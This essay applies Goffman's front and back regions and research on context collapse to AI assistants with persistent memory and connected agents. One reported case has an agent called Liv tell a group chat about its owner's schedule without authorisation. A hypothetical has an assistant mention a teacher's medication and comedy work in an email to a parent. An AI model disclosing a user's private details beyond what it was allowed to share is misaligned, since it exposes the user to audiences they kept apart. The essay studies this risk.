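# Context collapse in AI assistants: Goffman's front and back stage and users' selective self-presentation

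## Front stage, back stage and assistants that remember

Context collapse is the merging of audiences or settings that a person had kept apart. For example, an employer might see a joke that someone wrote for old school friends, and the writer then has to answer to both audiences at once. Social media researchers popularized the term. It is now relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT because a person may tell one assistant about a job, a marriage, a debt and an illness in a single week, and the assistant may keep notes on all of it. AI engineers also use the phrase in a separate sense, for the loss of detail when a model rewrites or overfills its own working text.

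### Goffman's two regions

The idea behind the term comes from the sociologist Goffman (1956), who described everyday social life, especially at work, as if it were theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*. The University of Edinburgh published the book as a research monograph, and an enlarged American edition followed in 1959. Goffman wanted to know how people guide the impression others form of them, and what they can and cannot do while keeping it up. He acknowledged in the preface that his evidence ranged from careful studies to colourful memoirs. He offered the resulting framework as a guide worth testing in case studies, which is the safest way to treat it.

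A performance, in this vocabulary, is what a person does before particular observers to give them a certain impression, though Goffman's formal definition is wider and covers everything a participant does on an occasion that influences the others present. The word does not imply fraud, since many performers believe entirely in their part. Goffman calls those who don't believe in it cynical, but their motives may be kind, as when a doctor gives a placebo for the good of a patient who longs for one. All performers make a claim. Someone who behaves as a competent professional asks to be treated as one, and for the moment gives up the claim to be anything else. If a contradicting fact comes out, the performer is embarrassed and everyone present is unsure how to go on, because they had all been acting on the claim.

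The front region, or front stage, is where a performance is given. The back region, or backstage, is where people prepare the impression given by that performance and knowingly contradict it. Goffman saw an example while studying an island community of crofters, or small-holding farmers, where a married couple of crofter origins ran the tourist hotel. British middle-class manners prevailed in the dining room, but in the kitchen, where the staff spent their day, people dressed, ate and kept house as crofters did. The maids and managers quarrelled over the doors between the two rooms. The maids wanted them open so they could carry trays through, see whether the guests were ready, and stay in contact with the people they had taken the job to learn about. The managers wanted them closed because the guests took them for middle-class people, and a look into the kitchen would have spoiled that impression.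 Hardly a day passed without somebody angrily banging the doors open or shut. Goffman suggests that a kick-door, or a small pane of glass to look through, would have helped.

The maids were already playing servants and felt they had little to lose if a guest glanced into the kitchen, but the managers could lose a good deal from the same glimpse. Whether the kitchen was secret therefore depends on whose performance one has in mind.

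People still perform backstage rather than simply being themselves. "Front" and "back" describe how a place is used for one performance at one time, so the same room can be both. An executive's private office displays his rank to visitors, and it is also where he loosens his tie and keeps a bottle for colleagues of the same standing. He still has an audience after the visitors leave, because colleagues want one another to think they are loyal and reliable.

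Goffman defines a region as any place with some barrier to perception around it, and the barrier depends on the medium. Thick glass in a broadcasting control room blocks sound but not sight. In radio and television, backstage is wherever the camera is not pointing or the microphone is not live. Goffman describes an announcer who holds the sponsor's product up to the camera with one hand and holds his own nose with the other, out of shot. Everyone in the hotel could see whether the door was open, but an announcer's barrier can disappear "at the flick of a switch" without the announcer noticing, and professionals tell many stories of colleagues who thought they were off the air.

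### How an assistant remembers

A language model, the program that produces an assistant's replies, does not ordinarily retain a conversation once it ends. It works from the user's message, the earlier part of the same chat, and any instructions the company has added. Persistent memory, a store of facts about a user that an assistant carries from one conversation into later ones, is therefore a separate system built around the model.

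Suppose a man asks on Monday how to sleep better, and mentions that his wife moved out in October. During the chat or later, a model picks out what looks worth keeping and writes it as a plain sentence, such as "User separated from his wife in October and sleeps badly". The software saves the sentence under his account, outside the chat. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks for help planning his working week. Before the model answers, the software adds stored notes to the model's input. A simple design adds all of them, while others search for notes relevant to the request and add only those. Such a search commonly compares numerical representations of meaning, so a question about early meetings can bring up a note about sleep even if they share no words. The model then answers much as if he had mentioned his sleep on Thursday.

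That may be exactly what he wants. On Friday he asks for a cover letter, and now the same note is useless at best.

The note also contains less than the chat did. The man was asking about sleep and mentioned the separation only to explain why he was lying awake. A ten-word sentence may leave out most of that context.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, now differs greatly from the simple design. The technology news site Thurrott reports that its memory began in April 2024 with users asking it to remember particular things, and that a year later it could refer to all of a user's past chats. The 2026 version curates memories in the background and keeps an up-to-date summary of each user. Memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and, depending on plan and region, content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory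 in ChatGPT*. Saved memories are stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat may leave behind a memory made from it. ChatGPT searches the user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the response. Users can correct, delete or switch off much of this.

OpenAI evaluates the system against three objectives. ChatGPT should carry useful context forward so that users don't have to repeat themselves. It should act on stated preferences, such as being vegetarian. It should also update its memory as time passes, so that it doesn't treat a birthday party planned for next Saturday as upcoming after the date has passed. These are sensible tests of how well an assistant remembers, but they don't measure whether a fact from one conversation belongs in another. A system could do better on all three while bringing up the man's separation in more places.

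### Agents that read and act through other accounts

An assistant that only has memory mostly repeats a user's words back to that user. A connected agent, an assistant that can read from and act through the user's other accounts, such as email and calendar, can also interact with other people.

Once a user grants access to, say, a mail account, the model can write a request in a fixed format, such as a search for messages from the user's landlord. The software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's working text. The model then writes another request, which may be a further search or a command to send a reply. Designers often separate permission to read from permission to act because reading brings the words of the landlord, and of anyone else who has written to the user, into the model's working text, while acting can show parts of that text to other people.

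OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. They can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Keverenge reported on 2 December, in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026), that Dots had reached the $20-a-month plan. Personal accounts had previously needed a plan starting at $100 a month. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working between chats. A Dot with access to the user's inbox can check whether a recent purchase has gone on sale, and it asks before starting a price-match request. It can fill in website logins if the user permits, and the user approves every purchase. It can also use what ChatGPT remembers about the user's work.

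OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives everyday examples of jobs for the agent, including a higher household internet bill, an apartment search, a shift conflict among event volunteers and a search for leads for a side business. A person might well show a different face to the landlord, the volunteers and the customers, but the same agent deals with all of these jobs. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may also create new memories when it uses connected apps, though some sensitive sources and some kinds of app call prevent this. OpenAI next plans to give each Dot an email address, so that a user can copy it in on a scheduling thread and leave it to find a time that suits everyone. The agent would then be corresponding with people who never chose to use it.

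Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had launched a rival called Muse in the United States earlier that September. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and Social Media Today reported that it would connect to their Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that users decide which apps Muse connects to, and whether it may only read their mail or also send it. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. A separate system, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Muse can suggest an action, which Sentinel then allows, blocks or refers to the user.

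These checks apply mainly to actions. A user who approves an email has decided to send it, but still has to notice whether a clause in it came from an unrelated conversation. Muse is supposed to draw on details from other conversations, including ones a person mentioned only once. In Meta's example, Muse can suggest a menu for a dinner party and remember the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations.

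The provider, the company that runs the assistant, also holds its data. Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to its models by default, though users can turn this off. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations with its advertising systems, and it has promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. That would prevent Meta from reading the data, but it would not help in the cover letter example, where the note and the letter belong to the same man and the agent is working for him.

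### When information may pass on

Goffman's terms describe who sees what, but not when a fact may properly pass from one setting to another. For that question, many researchers turn to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Her theory, contextual integrity, defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than as secrecy. People often share intimate facts with doctors, banks and friends, and expect those facts to reach some people but not others.

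To judge an information flow, one has to specify five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may be passed on). For example, a patient (sender) tells her doctor (recipient) that she herself (subject) has had a relapse of depression (type of information), in confidence and for the purpose of treatment (transmission principle). If she were telling her employer the same information, the flow would break the norms of medicine, but most people would see nothing wrong if the recipient were a specialist who is also treating her. The flow would also break those norms if the recipient were still her doctor but the condition changed so that he could sell what she tells him.

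The same analysis applies to the dinner party. A friend has told the host that she cannot eat gluten, and the host tells Muse. The host is the sender, but the subject is the friend, who may never have used Muse. Using this information to plan the menu fits her reason for sharing it, but mentioning her illness to explain the menu to the other guests probably does not.

The man who sleeps badly is a harder case. The note in his file preserves the subject and the type of information, but not the condition under which he spoke, unless the designers have found a way to record that too. The hotel managers had reason to want the kitchen door shut even though the maids were the same people on both sides of it. Similarly, the man may have reason to keep what he said on Monday out of Friday's conversation, even though one could argue that no information has flowed, because he was talking to the same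 assistant both times. When a person tells one assistant different things in different settings, what may the assistant carry from one setting to another?

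## How people keep audiences apart, and what social media changed

People seldom have to ask each other that question, because they usually arrange for different settings to have different listeners. Goffman calls this audience segregation, meaning that the people who see someone in one role do not see that person in another.

### Priests and pharmacists

Goffman starts from the philosopher and psychologist William James, who held that a man has about as many social selves as there are groups whose opinion matters to him. In James's example, a youth who is demure in front of his parents and teachers "swears and swaggers like a pirate" among his tough friends. Goffman adds that each group tends to assume it sees the whole person, and the young man tends to let it. If a teacher turned up among the friends, they would all begin to doubt the version of him they knew.

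Some French Canadian priests liked to go swimming at the beach with friends, but thought it best to go with people from outside their own parish. The familiarity of the beach did not fit the distance and respect that their parish required, even though swimming was not shameful and would not have revealed any secrets. Much of what people keep from particular audiences is similarly harmless.

The pharmacist in an American drugstore had a hard time keeping his audiences apart because he could not choose who came in next. He might act like a salesman or a grubby stockman towards a customer who then produced a prescription. A moment later he might put on his spotless medical manner for a customer who wanted a three-cent stamp or a chocolate fudge sundae. Goffman argues that a performer who can't control who is watching doesn't know which character he will need from one moment to the next, and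 so plays none of them well.

People get this control by separating audiences in space or time. A firm of undertakers with two funerals on one day routes the mourners through the building so that the two parties never meet, since each should feel that the funeral home is a home away from home. In a furniture showroom, a clerk who is talking a customer out of a cheap suite has to stay out of earshot of a colleague who may be praising the same suite to someone else. A performer can also appear before different groups in the same room at different times, ideally with a few minutes in between to change manner. People who have risen or fallen a long way in the world often leave the place they came from to get away from those who saw an earlier performance that doesn't fit the present one.

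Goffman thinks audiences would often stop a performer who tried to give this up. Taking people at face value, as if they were only what their uniform suggests, saves the audience time and emotional energy. City life would become "unbearably sticky" for some if every contact meant sharing trials, worries and secrets. In Goffman's dated example, a man who wants a restful dinner may go to a waitress rather than a wife.

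Yet people also like to feel special to whoever is serving them. Goffman quotes the essayist C. E. M. Joad, who observed that a doctor has to pretend to remember his patients. The patient remembers every tablet from the last visit, can't believe that the doctor has forgotten, and is upset to find out. So someone who wants his doctor to remember everything about him may still not want his waitress to know anything.

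### When the wrong person walks in

Sometimes an outsider walks in on a performance meant for somebody else. In one of the two ways to recover that Goffman describes, everyone already present joins in switching to a performance that suits the newcomer. For example, when a guest they barely know interrupts their daily bickering, a husband and wife put the quarrel away at once and become almost as distant and friendly with each other as they are with the guest. They also drop any subject that the three of them cannot share.

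Alternatively, the performers can continue the same performance and treat the newcomer as someone who should have been there from the start. When a man drops in on friends and finds them giving a party, they usually welcome him loudly and coax him to stay. A lukewarm welcome would show him that they had left him out, and he might then wonder how friendly they had ever been.

Neither remedy works very well. The switch is rarely smooth enough to convince the intruder, and the original audience learns that the self they took to be the performer's real one was only one of several. Goffman thinks performers more often start preparing the show they would normally give the intruder while they are still giving the current one, which embarrasses everyone. They may then ignore the intruder or ask him to leave.

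These repairs are clumsy, but they all begin with someone noticing that a person has come in, as the couple can when their guest arrives. A speaker in a television studio can't see who has just started watching.

### From the television studio to the webcam

The media scholar Joshua Meyrowitz applied Goffman's idea to broadcasting in *No Sense of Place* (1985). He argued that electronic media had removed the barriers between social situations, and that this contributed to the rapid social change of 1960s America. Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, retell his example of Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, who used one style of speaking with black audiences and another with white ones. On national television he addressed both at once and could not seem authentic to both, so he had to choose. He used the style he used with black audiences, which engaged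 black viewers and alienated white ones.

Neither of Goffman's remedies would have helped Carmichael much. He had no pause in which to switch, and to welcome the white viewers warmly enough, he would have had to give a different speech. Television also gave him no immediate feedback, according to the textbook outline at A First Look, so he could not adjust to his viewers' reactions as he did in a lecture hall.

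In a 2002 MIT thesis that drew on Goffman and Meyrowitz, danah boyd wrote of "collapsed contexts". The phrase "context collapse" appeared in print a few years later, when boyd and the anthropologist Michael Wesch each used it, apparently independently. In *YouTube and You*, Wesch (2009) applied it to people who sit alone in front of a webcam and talk about their lives to nobody in particular. He and 15 undergraduate assistants took part in YouTube for 18 months, posting their own videos and comments. They watched more than 20,000 videos and closely examined more than 500 of the personal webcam videos.

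Many people making their first videos reported spending hours in front of the camera, unable to decide what to say. Wesch argues that they had too much context. Anyone might watch, including family, strangers and the speaker's own older self, and a manner that suits one viewer may not suit another. People usually decide how to behave by looking at who is present, which these speakers couldn't do. Their first videos were almost always awkward, and some made the awkwardness part of the performance.

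Other video makers confessed things to the camera that they had not yet told their closest friends or family. Wesch attributes this to the conditions of recording. The speaker is usually in a bedroom with the door shut, where nobody frowns or interrupts, and many feel uneasy if anyone is even within earshot. One video maker said that other people will be watching, but not at the moment of recording, "so you're more yourself."

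Freezing and confessing are opposite reactions, and Wesch's account is better at explaining each after the event than at predicting which one will happen. His evidence also leaves out the people who froze and gave up, since they posted nothing to examine. The finding still matters for any technology that people use alone, because speakers with no one else in the room may talk as though they had no audience, even when they know they have one.

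### What Twitter users did about it

Marwick and boyd used Twitter to ask its users whom they imagined reading their tweets, what made someone seem authentic, and which subjects they wouldn't tweet about. They posted the questions to their own followers, many of whom passed them on. They also wrote to a sample of people posting publicly, to some users with between 1,000 and 15,000 followers, and to the 249 individuals among the 300 most-followed accounts. They received 226 answers from 181 users.

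Hardly anyone on Twitter could know who was reading their posts, so people imagined a reader. Some pictured a room full of friends, and one pictured a fellow nerd. Others said they wrote only for themselves, and users with very large followings tended to speak of fans or a community.

When they decided what to leave out, they pictured a much less friendly reader. Marwick and boyd call this the "nightmare reader", the parent, partner or boss who would be the most sensitive member of the audience. Respondents avoided dating, marital trouble, bodily functions, complaints about an employer, religion and politics. One had become careful after being threatened with a lawsuit and loss of work over a tweet. If everyone writes for the strictest person who might be looking, they post only what is safe for the whole audience. These users worried far less about complete strangers than about people who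 already knew them.

Some users tried to balance their audiences instead. Soraya Darabi, then social media strategist for *The New York Times*, had 472,000 followers and knew they were mostly interested in media and marketing. She wrote about those subjects, added a little about music to sound like a person, and never mentioned romance. She also asked a few close friends to check whether she looked too much like a marketer or was getting too personal. Professional image-makers also put two meanings into one sentence. In Marwick and boyd's example, George W. Bush alluded to hymns and Bible verses throughout his speeches, which pleased Evangelical listeners without putting off the rest.

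Marwick and boyd did not aim for a representative sample, and they do not know how many people saw their questions, so the study doesn't show how common any of these habits was. The answers may also have been a form of self-presentation, because respondents replied publicly or by direct message, often from the account whose image they were managing. Someone who says on Twitter that he tweets to no one may mean it, or may know that audiences like people who seem indifferent to them. Marwick and boyd make much the same point about their most-followed respondents.

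### One person, several accounts

In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told an interviewer that "having two identities for yourself is an example of a lack of integrity." *Everybody Puts Their Whole Life on Facebook* (2018), a study of how LGBTQ youth manage their identities online, interprets this as a criticism of people who hide behind pseudonyms to troll or defame, and objects that he trivialised those who have no choice but to manage several identities. He seems to have meant something broader, because in the same interview he predicted that people would soon stop having one image for co-workers and another for everyone else they knew. Nicholas Carr cites both remarks in Rough Type's *From context collapse to content collapse*.

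When a young person is out to friends but not to parents, keeping those audiences apart has little to do with integrity. A site that requires real names and shows posts to everyone by default is risky for them. *Collapsing occupational identities on social media* reports that LGBTQ users and sex workers in particular tend to prefer places where they can be anonymous or present themselves with more nuance. Many people keep a second, "fake" Instagram account for a small circle and are often franker there than on the account that carries their name. The small audience lets them be frank, but it also makes a leak worse, because what gets out is what they could not say in public.

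People can also separate their audiences without leaving the site. Stefanie Duguay's 2016 study of sexual identity on Facebook found that some users wrote ambiguously on purpose, so that particular readers would understand and the wider audience would not. Bush used hymns in the same way, but these users had much more to lose from being misread.

People without a stigmatised identity may also want several accounts. The interview study *Repacking 'Privacy' for a Networked World* describes Alice, who worked with both a local council and the police. She kept a separate account for each and did not want the two "to get jumbled up", and she also had her own accounts at home. She was anonymous only when discussing her trouble conceiving on the parenting site BabyCentre. She was willing to talk about it at length with strangers, but did not want people to find it when she went for a job interview.

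Alice worries about a record, and records also bring back audiences that people thought they had left behind. Sarmiento (2024), writing about ethnographic research with teenagers, therefore counts the distortion of time, along with the flattening of audiences, as a form of context collapse. Goffman's upwardly mobile performer could leave an old audience behind by moving to another town, but a teenager's old posts may still be there when new friends look for them.

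### Whether the platform is to blame

Jessica Vitak wrote in 2012 of the "flattening out" of audiences but did not specify who flattens them. In 2013, the sociologists Jenny Davis and Nathan Jurgenson set out their reading of the literature in The Society Pages' *Context Collapse* and asked readers what they had missed or misrepresented. They took up the question of who does the flattening in 2014.

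Davis and Jurgenson divide context collapse into two kinds. In a context collusion, people bring their audiences together on purpose, as a couple does by inviting both families and all their friends to a wedding. In a context collision, audiences merge unintentionally, as when someone jokes about a colleague who turns out to be listening, or a company accidentally makes its users' private information public. The distinction is helpful because the same audiences can merge in either way. A bride who seats her boss beside her grandmother has had months to prepare, and the guests know what kind of occasion it is, while someone whose boss stumbles on their family photographs has neither advantage. Davis and Jurgenson also argue that a site's design and its users' habits together cause collapse or lessen it.

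The anthropologist Elisabetta Costa, in *Social Media as Practices*, goes much further. She spent 15 months in 2013 and 2014 in Mardin, a town in the Kurdish region of southeast Turkey, studying people aged 15 to 35. She took part in their lives online and offline, conducted more than 100 in-depth interviews and gave out almost 300 questionnaires. One young man could not believe that people in Milan and London had only one Facebook account each.

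Fatih, a 35-year-old furniture shop owner, had twelve accounts. He used separate ones for relatives, work friends, old school friends and business, and several more for different kinds of female friends, whom he did not want his family to know about. Two were in the names of his small children. He would not discuss the two he used for politics.

Two to four accounts were more common. Besim, an 18-year-old student, had three. The first was a public profile under his own name, with over a thousand contacts, where he looked handsome and well dressed. He used the second, under a false name, to joke with schoolmates, and shared the third with his girlfriend and a few close male friends. He hid the second from his girlfriend because she disapproved of his having other girls as contacts. Isilay, a young woman, used a false name and a picture of a baby because her parents thought social media was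 improper for an unmarried woman.

People in Mardin saw this as the normal way to use Facebook, not as a way around the software. They also closed accounts after a break-up or a quarrel, which usually removed the old posts, and opened new ones. On the public page, which relatives and neighbours could all see, they posted stiff, flattering portraits. Costa compares this page to a local wedding, where extended families gather in their best clothes to look at one another and everyone knows the rules. She concludes that contexts do not collapse on social media in Mardin, and that researchers had mistaken an Anglo-American habit for a property of the technology.

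Her point about habit is persuasive. People in Mardin used the same Facebook as everyone else, but they kept several identities on it, even though the company's founder favoured one per person. If the software were enough to cause context collapse, it should have done so there too.

The claim that nothing collapses is harder to accept, because relatives, neighbours and friends do meet on the public page, and people post formal, safe things for them. Costa likens this to a wedding. Marwick and boyd might well say that people are writing for their nightmare reader, and the portraits fit either description. Costa's informants also feared above all that somebody would steal a photograph and use it to dishonour the family, so they evidently knew that the barriers between their audiences could fail.

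I would not, on this evidence, drop technology from the explanation.

 

Costa accepts that platforms have properties that shape what people do, though she thinks nobody can know those properties apart from how people use them. The users in Mardin also depended on Facebook's design. Facebook held all twelve of Fatih's accounts on its own computers, but it did not show the readers of one what he had written on another, and it let him decide which account to speak from. Local habit can determine how far audiences merge when a service leaves that choice to its users, but it has less influence when the service makes the choice for them.

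Pagh (2020) agrees with Costa that collapse is not built into platforms, but describes a form of it that comes from being able to do several things in the same place and has little to do with being seen. People find it harder to divide their time and attention among the activities, and some feel they are losing control of their day. They then look for ways to keep the activities apart.

The linguists Szabla and Blommaert (2018), in *Does context really collapse in social media interaction?*, attack the idea of an audience. They argue that people online pick out particular people to talk to each time they ask, quarrel or tell a story, rather than addressing a mass of merged groups. They tested this on a Facebook discussion among Polish migrants in the Netherlands, which ran for five days in March 2016 and drew 192 responses from 65 people. It began when a television journalist, whom they call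 Ala, asked to hear from Poles working in greenhouses. Several readers ignored the request and criticised her Polish. About an hour later she explained that she had left Poland at the age of four and was trying to write in Polish because that seemed right for the group.

Szabla and Blommaert find that people coped with all this by normal means, and that contexts expand rather than collapse. Ala's hour can also support the older view that contexts collapse. She had written as a reporter looking for sources, but had to answer to people who were judging her as a Pole. The case does show how quickly someone can repair such a muddle when the critics make themselves known. A transcript cannot include the members who read the thread and decided to keep quiet, and the nightmare reader, if there was one, would have affected them most.

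### What these studies can show

Interviews are a good way to learn that a practice exists and why people think they do it. Nobody would have guessed from Facebook's design that Fatih had twelve accounts. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a practice is, and weaker still of what causes it. People may not remember what they decided not to post, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid researchers. Costa could check some of what people told her against what they did, because she lived among them and studied the photographs of 200 participants. But Mardin differs from an American city in family honour, political surveillance and much else, so comparing the two cannot show which difference explains the extra accounts.

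Experiments can deliberately bring separate audiences together. In a 2004 study, Charles Bond and colleagues filmed students describing a teacher honestly to one fellow student, dishonestly to another, and then to both together. With both listening, the students became hesitant and evasive, and they looked and sounded deceptive. In a 2000 study, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues had participants play a studious nerd to one person and a party animal to another. The participants kept up both characters when they later met the two people together. It may be easier to maintain two personas in front of both audiences than to give them two accounts of the same teacher, but two laboratory studies of brief acquaintances are limited evidence.

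All of these listeners were human, and some of the findings depend on that. Bond's students faltered in front of two people who could compare what they had heard. Carmichael lost viewers who could take offence, and Ala had critics who could answer back. In Mardin, people made their public pages more presentable for relatives who would gossip. Without a listener who can form an opinion of the speaker, there is no reason to expect the same embarrassment.

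People may hold back simply because they believe a nightmare reader could see their words. Twitter users did so for a boss who might never have looked. Alice was comfortable with the strangers on BabyCentre but worried that a later reader might search for her name. The confessions Wesch described depended on nobody else being in the room, and the trouble with divided attention that Pagh described could arise with no audience at all.

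*Through the Newsfeed Glass*, in a discussion of social media, quotes a 1984 observation by Sara Kiesler and colleagues that for someone typing at a terminal "it almost seems as though the computer itself is the audience". They were describing people who wrote to other people and could forget about them. Someone who types to an assistant is, for the moment, writing to the computer, and may have no particular human reader in mind to be careful around.

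## What Goffman's account predicts for an assistant, and where it fails

Goffman devoted a chapter to people who are close to a performance without being its audience, such as servants, lawyers, hairdressers and confidants. These people differ in what they learn about the performer and why they keep quiet about it. An assistant resembles several of them.

### Destructive information

Goffman uses the term "destructive information" for facts that would discredit a performance if the audience learned them. Every performance has such facts, and there were many in the managers' kitchen at the island hotel.

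Goffman calls a secret "entrusted" if the holder has to keep it to be what he claims to be. A lawyer who reveals a client's improprieties, for example, spoils both the client's show of innocence in court and the lawyer's own show of trustworthiness. A secret is "free" if the holder could reveal it without looking any worse. Because entrusted secrets are safer, people try to make those who hold their secrets treat them as entrusted.

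Goffman uses the term "latent secrets" for destructive facts that nobody has yet collected and put into a usable form, and he notes that keeping them latent is a different problem from keeping a secret. His example is the editor of a union newspaper who feared for his job and refused to have a professional survey made of his readers. Without a survey, nobody could prove that hardly anyone read the paper. The editor only had to refuse the survey, whereas someone whose assistant keeps an up-to-date summary of her has to stop the collection of facts that is already under way.

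### Discrepant roles

You can usually tell what people know from their role. Performers know both the impression they are giving and the facts that contradict it, and they move between the front and back regions. The audience sees only the front region, and outsiders see neither. Goffman uses the term "discrepant roles" for people whose access to information doesn't match any of these three roles.

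A non-person is someone whom others treat as absent even though he is in the room. The classic case is a servant, and Goffman adds stenographers and broadcasting technicians at important ceremonies. He quotes the English writer Frances Trollope, who heard American slaveholders discuss the people they enslaved, in front of them, "exactly as if they were incapable of hearing." The role therefore depends more on rank than on what a person can hear. An assistant that takes the minutes of a meeting or sorts an inbox fits the role well, and people may forget about it much as they forget about the stenographer. The comparison fails when the user starts a conversation with the assistant, because users ask it for personal advice they wouldn't ask of a stenographer, such as how to sleep better after a separation.

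A service specialist is paid to build or repair the front that a client shows to others. Hairdressers and dentists work on the client's appearance, while lawyers and accountants work on what the client will say. An assistant that drafts a cover letter works on what the user will say, as a lawyer does for a client.

Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, found many examples of backstage work in 1,250 interviews about using AI on the job. An early-years educator had given an AI old observations of children so that it could write the daily notes to parents in the educator's style. The educator hid this from colleagues and had begun to worry that someone would notice the difference in quality if the educator ever wrote a note unaided. A medical student asked an AI questions that seemed too embarrassing to ask a senior doctor, and then presented cases to the senior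 with more confidence. Van Nuenen and colleagues argue that the AI had replaced the senior as a backstage teammate, so the senior became another audience for the student to impress.

When uncertainty came up in the interviews, workers let AI hide it in 93.2% of cases and resisted in 1.8%. They were much more protective of their own voice and of their ability to stand behind their work. A language model sorted most of the answers, and two people who checked 50 transcripts largely agreed with it. The participants came from crowdworking sites and described their own conduct, so the figures reflect what such workers are willing to report.

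To do the job, a specialist may have to learn as much destructive information about the client as the client has, or more. The client learns nothing comparable about the specialist, who also doesn't have to face the audience. Goffman uses this imbalance to explain why professional ethics so often demands discretion. He gives the example of psychotherapists, who promise to keep silent about what they have learned, except to their supervisors.

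Some specialists, such as parents, schoolteachers and drill sergeants, teach a performer how to make the right impression while standing in for the audience that will later judge him. People often feel uneasy around these trainers afterward because, as Goffman remarks, a performer can forget how foolish he once was but cannot make the trainer forget. An assistant that helped someone rehearse for a first job interview may still have a record of the bad answers, but the user can delete it.

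A confidant hears much the same things without being paid, out of friendship and trust. A husband, for example, tells his wife about the day's office intrigues and bluffs, and she reads over his letter of resignation to make sure it has the right tone. Goffman observed that clients often try to turn their specialists into confidants, especially when the specialist's work is only to listen and talk, perhaps to ensure their discretion.

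*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a 2026 study of health information in ChatGPT's memory, draws on earlier research to explain why people are so open with ChatGPT. Its polite and validating replies lead users to see a supportive confidant or a medical expert rather than a system processing data, according to the study. But a wife keeps her husband's secrets because she is fond of him, and a therapist keeps a client's because the profession requires it. An assistant's politeness is not evidence of fondness or professional duty.

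Goffman's go-between learns the secrets of two sides and carries messages between them. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes a similar case. Borges built an agent called Liv to manage his own affairs, then brought it into nine group chats with friends. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv told the group that Borges's day looked open apart from a family call at 11pm. He had not authorised it to share that. The friends realised how much information Liv must have about him and pressed it for gossip, which it declined to give. Information also travelled the other way when a mother who had agreed to Liv's presence posted a photograph of her baby, which went into a system that only Borges controlled. Liv therefore received information from both sides, but it differed from Goffman's go-between, who lets each side believe that he is more loyal to it, because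 everybody knew that Liv was Borges's agent.

Goffman's informer gets backstage by pretending to belong to the team, and then betrays the team to its audience. An assistant that misjudges a draft and puts a private fact into an email isn't pretending, so its mistake is more like a slip of the tongue. Goffman counts slips among "unmeant gestures", small accidents that contradict the impression a performer is trying to give. The audience hears a slip in the performer's own voice, and the reader of an email sent by an assistant from a user's account likewise takes it as the user's own words. "Informer" would better describe a company that promised confidentiality and secretly sold what it heard.

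### A teacher and her assistant

Suppose a secondary school teacher also performs stand-up comedy under the name Dot Marlowe. She uses one assistant with persistent memory for everything. On Sunday it helps her plan a week of algebra. On Monday night she asks whether the antidepressant she started two weeks ago could be making her groggy in the mornings. On Wednesday it helps her tighten a routine in which Dot, who is twice divorced and drinks in the stationery cupboard, feuds with her head teacher.

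She wants parents and pupils at school to see her as patient and dependable, so Dot is destructive information there. Her colour-coded algebra worksheets would be destructive information at the comedy club, because people who had seen them might not believe in Dot. The antidepressant wouldn't necessarily discredit her anywhere, but she would rather the head teacher didn't hear about it.

She is backstage with the assistant for her work, her health and her comedy at once. A generation ago she might have swapped worksheets with a colleague, asked a pharmacist about the tablets and tried the jokes out on another comic, and those three people would probably never have met.

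Then she connects the assistant to her school email and lets it answer routine messages. A parent asks to meet on Thursday, either at eight in the morning or in the evening. The assistant could reply that Thursday is difficult and offer Friday at four. Or it could explain that she finds mornings hard on her new medication and has a comedy gig that night. That reply would be true and friendly, and she might have written it herself to a close friend. If she reads drafts before they go out, she will probably catch it. Otherwise, she may first learn of it when the head teacher asks to see her.

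A vaguer reply might be that she is never free on Thursday evenings and would like to avoid early starts for the next few weeks. This leaves out the comedy and the drug, and she might approve it without thinking further.

An assistant can also bring up something unwelcome when nobody else is reading. The next Sunday she goes back to her algebra, and the assistant suggests opening the lesson with Dot's joke about the photocopier and keeping the marking light while she gets used to the tablets. Nobody has learned anything new about her, but she may still wish the assistant hadn't brought these things up.

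### Five predictions

Goffman wrote about places such as hotels and funeral parlours, not software. The following predictions are inferences from his account, and any of them could fail even if he was right about the places he studied.

1. Users will sort what they say by setting. Even with a single assistant, they will keep separate chats, turn memory off for some subjects, or take those subjects to another account or product. People divide up their helpers as well as their audiences. In Goffman's example, a patient who had a front to keep up before his doctor might go to a pharmacist to cure a venereal disease.

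2. Users will tell a discreet helper more than they would tell an audience. A client has to show the lawyer where the case is weak, or the lawyer can't help. The prediction depends on the word "discreet", so the same people should say less once they learn that an employer can read their chats.

3. Exposure will come mainly when the assistant writes or acts in front of other people. The teacher is backstage for as long as she is only chatting. Her audiences learn something when an email goes out or an entry appears in a shared calendar. If most of the harm turned out to come from stolen or published chat records, this prediction would be wrong.

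4. Users will dislike being reminded of another self, even in private, much as people are uneasy around a former trainer. Joad's patient did want to be reminded of his tablets, but by his doctor, in the setting where they belonged.

5. Where separation fails, users will withhold things or say only what suits every audience. Twitter users did this for their nightmare reader. The teacher might stop mentioning the comedy, or ask about the tablets only in words that she wouldn't mind a parent reading.

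Sorting and holding back could together explain almost any behaviour, so a researcher testing these predictions has to find out whether users had a way to keep their subjects apart and whether they believed it worked. Users who had a way to do this and trusted it should sort, and the others should hold back.

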